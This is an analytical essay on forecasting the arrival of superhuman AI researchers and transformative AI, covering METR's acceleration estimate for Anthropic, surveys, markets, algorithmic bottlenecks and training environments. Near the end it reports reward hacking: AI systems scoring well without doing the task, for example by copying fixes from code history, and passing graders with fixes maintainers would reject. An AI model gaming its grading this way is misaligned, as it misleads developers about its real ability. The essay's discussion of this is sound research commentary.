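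The August forecasts looked too slow within three months. In early November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

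METR's report was the biggest single reason for their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main methods gave these medians for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Median |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
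| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on one company's data. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the update, describes how much of the evidence outsiders can check. METR published the curve behind the 1.9 figure, but other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The 80% figure was explicitly a guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

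The surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone trusted the model at 70% in August, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 15% chance if it was wrong. Bayes' rule lowers their trust to 38%. Doubting the model would normally shift the forecast toward the fallback's later dates, but here the model had predicted progress that was too slow, so the doubt also supports earlier dates.

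The first method in the table does not account for this loss of trust, because it still uses the same equations. It discards the runs that disagree with METR's estimate and takes a date from the small fraction that remain. The predicted dates are later if the runs must also show AI speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. In August Halstead had mentioned a rumoured backlog of improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that might lift progress above its trend in 2026. If that explains part of the acceleration, extending the recent trend would give dates that are too early.

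Other forecasters revised their timelines less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also argues that many people were only correcting an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If so, the size of the November revisions reflects flaws in the August forecasts as much as new evidence.

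### Modes reported as medians

Press reports have made the group's record look more erratic than it is. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was never 2027, but in October 2026 *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) said he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 in January. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent this misunderstanding. It explains that 2027 was their modal year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later.

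Comparing an old mode with a new median can make a forecast look delayed when it hasn't changed. The imaginary forecaster in the first section had a mode of 2028 and a median at the end of 2031. A reporter who published the mode one year and the median the next would announce a three-year delay.

The article was also out of date. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved earlier twice before it appeared, from late 2029 in January 2026 to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change, which also moved Lifland's median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Faster growth in METR's measurements led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three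 years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At four months a doubling, that reduction alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

Another reason not to treat the scenario's dates as medians is that it was written one period at a time until it reached an ending. Choosing the most likely next step each time tends to produce a story that moves too fast. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 75% chance of taking four months and a 25% chance of taking 28 months. If every stage takes its most likely time, the project takes 20 months. But the chance that no stage runs late is only 0.75⁵, or 24%. Exactly one late stage is more likely, at 40%, so the mode and median for the project are both 44 months.

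### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord argues for a broad distribution, starting from the disagreement among well-informed people. If they have heard each other's arguments and still disagree, the evidence is probably not strong enough to settle the matter, and none of them has a good reason to be nearly certain. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. A smooth curve fitted to those figures puts nearly 40% of the probability after 2045.

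Averaging the three August forecasts with equal weights illustrates Ord's approach. The combined forecast has a median of about September 2028 and a 90th percentile of about 2046. Kokotajlo's forecast pulls the median earlier, but the late dates in the other two remain in the average. Lifland's tail keeps a third of its original weight, however confident the other forecasters are.

Different ways of combining forecasts can give quite different answers. If one person is sure of 2030 and another is sure of 2070, averaging the dates gives 2050, which neither believes. Averaging the probabilities gives even odds on 2030 and 2070. This second method is better for judging the chance of a long delay because it preserves the disagreement. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that large surveys also require a choice of curve. Each respondent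 gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a full curve to each person's answers before combining them. With only three points, the choice of curve determines much of the tail.

The harder problem is deciding whose opinion to include. Replacing Kokotajlo with Ord in the average above would raise the chance of a wait beyond 2045 from about 10% to 23%, though this exaggerates the effect because Ord is forecasting a more demanding milestone. Averaging doesn't show which group of three forecasters is better.

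Kokotajlo and colleagues give some weight to AI company researchers who expect automated AI research soon. They argue that if nobody at those companies thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must count as evidence that some do. The logic is right, but the evidence may be very weak. AI companies employ many researchers and attract optimists, so a few would probably hold this view even if an Automated Coder were decades away.

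Past accuracy is a better reason to weight one person more than another. In the comments on the August update, one reader welcomed the group's range of views and suggested scrutinising the others only if one forecaster did much better on predictions whose dates had passed. Another reader was troubled that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not moved closer together as the dates approached, and asked which milestones would settle the disagreement. Lifland replied that the ratio between the waits they forecast was a poor measure, since forecasts of one day and ten days would justify much the same action, but agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning.

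By November both expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a compromise would be, because new information caused it. But it shouldn't count as two independent confirmations, because both were responding mainly to the same METR report, and an error in that report would probably make both forecasts wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys provide a much larger sample of opinion. These are the dates by which researchers, taken together, saw an even chance of each milestone:

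| Survey year | Machines better at every task, or human-level | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | |
| 2019 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first three dates are similar, but the forecasts behind them changed more than that suggests. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, also gives new forecasts from people who had taken part in 2016. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait had grown longer in those three years. New participants gave 2060, close to the 2016 result.

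The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, compared with about 700 a year earlier, and drew them from six leading conferences and journals instead of two. AI Impacts, the research group that ran it, reports that the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades in the 14 months between the surveys, depending on the question, and that individuals disagreed a great deal. The change in the sample makes it hard to know how much of the drop came from people changing their minds, though ChatGPT was released in that period. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

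Slow adoption can't fully explain the gap between the two 2023 dates, although Sarma and colleagues say the later one also requires economic deployment. The question for that date was when occupations would become *fully automatable*, which is different from when employers would automate them. Different participants answered the two questions, so few individuals had to confront the inconsistency.

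The wording has an especially large effect for anyone who uses the surveys as a fallback. Starting from 2023, a constant yearly chance of 2.8%, almost the same as the 3% in the worked example, gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2047, while a yearly chance of 0.7% reaches 50% only in 2116. For the forecaster in that example, who has 70% trust in the model, the 90th percentile would be about 2064 with the first rate and about 2174 with the second, so the choice between two similar questions moves that date by more than a century.

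The surveys are now mainly useful as history. Most of the evidence behind today's short timelines is newer than October 2023, and the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by almost three decades about when AI would solve a major mathematical problem. The surveys still show that experts in the field have long considered a wait of several decades plausible, and that publishing research on AI doesn't by itself make someone good at forecasting it.

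### Newer panels and forecasting markets

Asking the same people repeatedly avoids the problem of a changing sample. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, the experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth round, which included new questions on when AGI will arrive and what could block it, and repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

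The panel's forecasts are easy to misread without the exact question wording. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. The institute first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The predicted percentage equals the probability only if the whole panel is sure to agree on what happened. Someone who was certain that progress would fall near the boundary of rapid progress, and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its report after criticism from readers, including titotal.

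Comparing groups can also show what they disagree about. In a 2025 pilot, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would come to advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speed-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the median answers as 20% for experts in AI forecasting and 8% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become that capable.

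METR (2025) also asked what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Better measurements of what AI can do would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how much automating research would speed it up. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was roughly a doubling, which is a large acceleration but smaller than the threefold one in the pilot.

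The recent record favours giving the AI experts more weight, because superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the experts did over the following year and a half. Todd later scored five forecasts he had made for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Three outcomes fell within his ranges, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than he had forecast. This is a small sample of forecasts covering a year or two, and predicting the next benchmark result correctly doesn't show that someone can judge the chance of a 30-year delay.

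Prediction markets and similar sites let people update their forecasts whenever news arrives. Sarma and colleagues found that in early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models that project from computing power were in the 2030s. On Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts without using money, about 2,000 people gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026, before most of that year's advances.

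Markets are much less informative about the chance that AGI takes decades, because traders have little reason to correct those prices. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AGI has not arrived by 2050, and it costs 10 cents when you think it is worth 15. Your expected profit is 50%, but you have to wait more than 23 years to collect it, so the return is less than 2% a year. Government bonds often pay more with far less risk. Forecasting sites that don't use money have a similar weakness, since nobody will find out for decades who was right about 2050.

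These forecasts span almost nine decades:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations automatable | 2116 |

The range exaggerates how much people disagree today. The earliest date comes from the newest forecast and is for the narrowest milestone, while the two latest dates come from a survey more than three years old. Only the November forecast reflects the most recent acceleration, and it assumes that nobody substantially slows development.

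### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range of dates instead of acting as if the median were certain. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view, though his timeline is much shorter. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

A long project can still make sense under the combined forecast from the worked example, which gives a 74% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035. Someone who starts nine years of training at the end of 2026 has a 26% chance of finishing before it arrives. By the simplest calculation, the training is worthwhile if it makes their later work about four times as valuable as what they could do now. Under the aggressive model alone, their chance of finishing in time would be only 5%, and the later work would have to be 20 times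 as valuable. Modest doubt about a model can therefore change a career decision even when it hardly moves the median.

An organisation or a government can do both kinds of work more easily than an individual can, by having some people prepare for transformative AI arriving within two years while others train specialists, build institutions or start research that will take a decade. How it should divide its effort depends on more than the probability of each timeline. Preparing for early arrival is more urgent because there would be less time to do it, but long projects have to begin well before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish them.

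Decisions to slow development can also change the dates. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to miss that date, the overall chance is 48%. A government deciding whether to require a slowdown needs the 60% figure, because that is the risk if it does nothing, while a company deciding how many people to hire for 2028 needs the 48%.

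## Experiments and measurements on algorithmic bottlenecks

Many people who expect transformative AI to take a long time think algorithms will be the obstacle, but they can mean different things by this. AI may lack an essential method, such as a way to keep learning on the job, that extra computing power won't supply. New ideas may be getting harder to find. Or algorithms may improve only while training runs keep growing, in which case they would stop improving when compute stopped growing.

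If an essential method is missing, AI could keep improving on most tests and still fail at something important. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress will slow gradually unless research effort grows to compensate. Computer chips are the usual example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling transistor density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet density kept doubling because the industry kept hiring. Dependence on compute is the hardest of these problems to detect in advance, because compute has grown throughout the period forecasters have data for.

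### Where past efficiency gains came from

Epoch AI's older estimate was that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced that gain.

The first experiments were ablations, which remove part of a system to show how much it contributed. Each one replaced a single component of a small modern language model (3.6 million parameters) with an alternative and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

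| Component | Better version | Alternative | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps signals in the network at a stable size | Before each processing step | After each step | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
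| Schedule for the size of adjustments | Cosine | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

These gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four of the changes predicted a combined gain of 3.55-fold, but reversing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. At this scale, the complete modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and two further techniques brings the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

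Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether some inventions are worth more in larger training runs. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs over a similar range, and fitted this curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the prediction error, C is the computation used in training, and 1.9 is the estimated minimum error for any model. A is a constant, and α determines how quickly extra computation reduces the error. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's grows as C^0.39, so it increases by a factor of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's computation increases tenfold. A Transformer without the four later improvements had an α of 0.089, almost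 the same as the modern one, so the benefit of those improvements grows little with scale.

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers divided computation between network size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. Two years later, a team at DeepMind showed that network size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little computation in small runs but steadily more as runs get larger.

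At about 10²² FLOP, the scale of a notable model in 2023, the study's curves imply a 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from correcting the balance of model size and data. The other changes the study counted give a 2.6-fold gain. Together these multiply to about 3,360, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply, the first two changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain.

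The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and only train ever larger Transformers. Their algorithms will appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because larger runs widen the Transformer's lead, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who treats past gains as a steady flow of inventions may therefore be counting the growth of compute twice.

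### What small experiments cannot show

The study's largest runs used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its figures for 2023 extrapolate to about 65,000 times as much compute. Changing the difference between the two fitted values of α by 25% in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain across that range. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

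The experiments also leave out much of what has mattered recently. They did not test training data, and they cover methods only up to 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. They also warn that small experiments can miss an invention that pays off only at scale. For example, their formula for balancing model size and data gives a gain of only about 7% at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the Transformer, the biggest invention of the period, already had a several-fold advantage in the smallest runs, so it would have been easy to spot on cheap hardware.

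There is fairly good evidence that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, and weaker evidence that it relies on rare large inventions. Neither finding shows that transformative AI requires another such invention.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up, whereas progress at the leading companies should be slowing if ideas were getting much harder to find. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

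The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated acceleration is 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

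Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for this question.

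The acceleration has several other explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

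Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the analysis dates from April, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

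dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have bought more chips for experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR had ruled out only training compute, which is a different quantity.

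These objections weaken the case that AI is already speeding up its own development in a compounding way. They aren't evidence of a slowdown, since each includes the concession that Anthropic's models have been improving faster than before.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%.

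In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Reducing loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with nearly the same loss. Models became much more capable during those years, although someone looking only at pretraining could have concluded that the method was exhausted. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.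 Pretraining then began to improve again, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues that this removed a popular reason to expect a plateau.

A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not imply an equal acceleration in ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) adds Anthropic's own falling loss curve and notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Two broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

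The data also come from one company and a small test set drawn from its own code. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

Even if the break is real, AI may have contributed little to it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the fast rate will not last, because the backlog can be used only once. This explanation would also fit the ablation study, since algorithmic gains that depend on scale should appear when a company returns to larger runs.

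### How well AI chooses experiments

Automated researchers will be much less useful if they waste computing power on bad experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each run was limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

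Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the "taste". The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a taste score of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The leading models' taste score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

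The study is small, and the 95% interval around 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The best of a few recruited experts may also be much less capable than the best researchers at a leading company. The recent acceleration depends on the measure used, because the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no break in trend.

More importantly, the experimenters chose the problems. Models do worse when they have to decide what to work on. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. The test measures resemblance to human work, though, so a good proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly.

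Research proposals are hard to judge directly because experts often disagree about their quality. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. If an essential method is missing, finding it will probably depend more on choosing questions than on designing experiments, so AI may help less than TasteVal's result suggests.

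### The case that an essential idea is still missing

The two most common candidates for a missing method are continual learning and learning from few examples. Continual learning means making lasting improvements from experience while in use. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, made the best-known argument for its importance in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). A new employee becomes useful over months by absorbing feedback and noticing small mistakes, while a language model starts each job with the abilities it had on release. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. Notes and longer working memory help, but it isn't clear that they can replace learning.

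This obstacle has been known since at least 1989, when the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network trained on new material can abruptly lose what it learned before. Researchers still had no general solution when Patel was writing.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, focused more on learning from few examples in a November 2025 interview with Patel. A teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while developers train language models on tens of trillions. Sutskever argued that models generalise much worse than people and that the field needs new research as well as more scale.

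In a 2025 debate with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that a good proof or essay is weaker evidence of a general ability to think when a language model writes it than when a person does. People need that ability to write one, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI may still lack whatever lets people create new concepts, and that steady progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily bring AI closer to having it. Demski took the case for short timelines more seriously.

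As of 2026, some versions of this argument no longer hold. The claim that AI only reproduces mathematics people have already worked out is now untenable. Critics also said that language models couldn't reason through many steps, but developers overcame that limit with reasoning models. They said that pretraining had stopped producing gains, which the loss record contradicts, and that models couldn't choose sensible experiments, which TasteVal contradicts. Anyone who proposes a new limit should explain why it will last longer than these did.

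This pattern is persuasive but biased, because people notice that a limit has been overcome when a test shows it, and developers can train models for that same test. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Continual learning is much harder to score than mathematics, so it could remain a problem even as models master many benchmarks.

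Still, a missing idea would not necessarily delay transformative AI by decades. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and Sutskever expected AI that learns like a human in five to 20 years. Both made these forecasts before the results of 2026. Benson-Tilsen's much longer timeline also depends on the claim that the missing ideas are very hard to find.

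The disagreement also depends on whether AI research requires continual learning. An AI that can't learn a lawyer's job over six months may still be able to run machine-learning experiments, since these are short and leave written results. If so, companies could automate much of AI research first and use the automated research to look for a continual learning method. But if research also requires judgement that people acquire only through years of experience, the lack of continual learning would slow the search for such a method.

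### Whether chips would limit automated research

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Faster teams can write and debug experiments in hours instead of days, but they must then wait for time on the chips, as O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. Tadepalli expresses this with a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

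software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With compute fixed, the equation implies that ten times as much research labour makes progress only 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it 12.6 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour. The equation makes one optimistic assumption, which is that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster.

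Choosing better experiments can partly make up for limited compute. TasteVal defines a score of 2.3 as equivalent to having 2.3 times as much experiment compute, which would speed up research by about 45% in Greenblatt's model (2.3^0.45). The study's uncertainty range corresponds to a speedup of 6% to 94%. If more chips increase experiment compute 2.6-fold a year, the rate Kwa assumed for compute in general, that growth alone would speed up research by about 54% a year, not accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

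How much the limit matters also depends on the size of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips that went on sale in 2017. A large AI company could run thousands of such studies at once, and studies of that size would be enough to reveal an invention as useful as the Transformer. Finding something like the corrected balance of model size and training data would need much larger tests, and even a company with millions of automated researchers could run only a few of those at a time.

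Limited compute for experiments is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts in which research becomes a hundred times faster within months. It would slow the search for a missing method, but research would not fall below its present pace unless companies also lost access to chips. The effect of an end to growth in compute is a separate economic question.

### How hard the missing idea would have to be to find

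For an idea to delay transformative AI beyond 2045, it has to resist 19 more years of research. If automation doubles the speed of the search, that is equivalent to 38 years at the human pace, and if it quadruples the speed, 76 years. The table shows the chance that the idea is still missing at the end of 2045, for three assumptions about how likely human researchers alone would be to find it in a given year:

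| Speed of the search | 5% a year | 2% a year | 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 38% | 68% | 91% |
| Twice as fast | 14% | 46% | 83% |
| Four times as fast | 2% | 22% | 68% |

Choosing the most realistic column is largely a matter of judgement. Sutskever's forecast implies a yearly chance of at least 5%. Laplace's rule, applied to the 36 years from 1989 to 2025 without a general cure for forgetting, gives a yearly chance of 1 in 38, or 2.6%. That is probably too low, because far fewer people worked on neural networks for most of that time. A chance of 0.5% a year would mean the problem is unlike almost anything the field has solved since 2012.

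Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an essential method is missing and considers the three columns equally likely. The chance that the missing method alone delays transformative AI beyond 2045 is 20% at the human pace, 14% if the search goes twice as fast and 9% if it goes four times as fast. Quadrupling the speed only roughly halves the risk, because most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the method is extremely hard to find. Ruling out the 0.5% column would reduce the risk further, from 9% to under 4% at four times the human pace.

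These figures hold only if automation helps as much with finding new ideas as with the well-specified tasks METR measured. The tests of research judgement give some reason to doubt that it does. If choosing questions is half the work of finding the idea, and AI can't help with that half, then automation can at most double the speed of the search, however many automated researchers a company runs.

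## Evidence from practice on training-environment bottlenecks

Reinforcement learning requires something for the AI to practise on, as well as good algorithms and plenty of chips. Developers can produce huge numbers of exercises in mathematics and programming, but if an essential task has no such exercises, AI could stay bad at it for years.

### How practice becomes skill

A training environment combines a task, a setting in which an AI can attempt it, and a way of grading each attempt. Barber and Denain describe an example in an early 2026 article for Epoch AI, which draws on interviews with 18 people in the industry. The setting is a copy of the Airbnb website, and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. The AI receives a description of each page and responds by clicking and typing. A program then checks its answer and awards a score.

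The AI attempts the same task many times. Its choices are partly random, so some attempts succeed and others fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the AI's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely.

If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the algorithm has nothing to compare and the AI learns nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the AI already succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%, but at 0.1% it is only 6%. So developers need a series of easier tasks leading up to the hardest ones. They may drop a task once the AI succeeds about 70% of the time.

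### What makes an environment hard to build

The results of a business strategy or a medical treatment may take years to appear. By comparison, Cotra said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that AIs trained on Atari games in 2015 learned from results that came about seven seconds after they acted, and that by 2020, with more complex games, the delay had grown to between five and ten minutes.

Failed attempts can also be expensive or dangerous, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Cotra. A research tool that writes a bad report wastes a few minutes, but a shopping agent that makes a mistake spends somebody's money. People may not want to be test subjects while the AI learns.

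Suppliers worry most about unreliable grading. An AI may find a way to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a programming exercise, for example, it might look through later versions of the code and copy the fix. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with one of its models leaked information through the code's change history.

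Even when an AI passes its tests without cheating, its work may not be good. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that automatic graders accept. An AI trained on those grades would learn to pass the tests but would only partly learn to write code that maintainers want.

Running a training environment also takes computation. A copy of a spreadsheet program needs very little, but a realistic simulation of a factory, or of thousands of people responding to a new policy, could need more than the AI itself.

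### A million trials that take three months each

Suppose an AI has to learn how to rescue struggling shops, and it takes three months for the accounts to show whether a plan worked. If 10,000 shops took part at once, each could complete four trials a year, so a million trials would take 25 years. If each shop cost $100,000 a year to run, the training would cost $1 billion a year. A large AI company could afford that, so time is a bigger obstacle than money.

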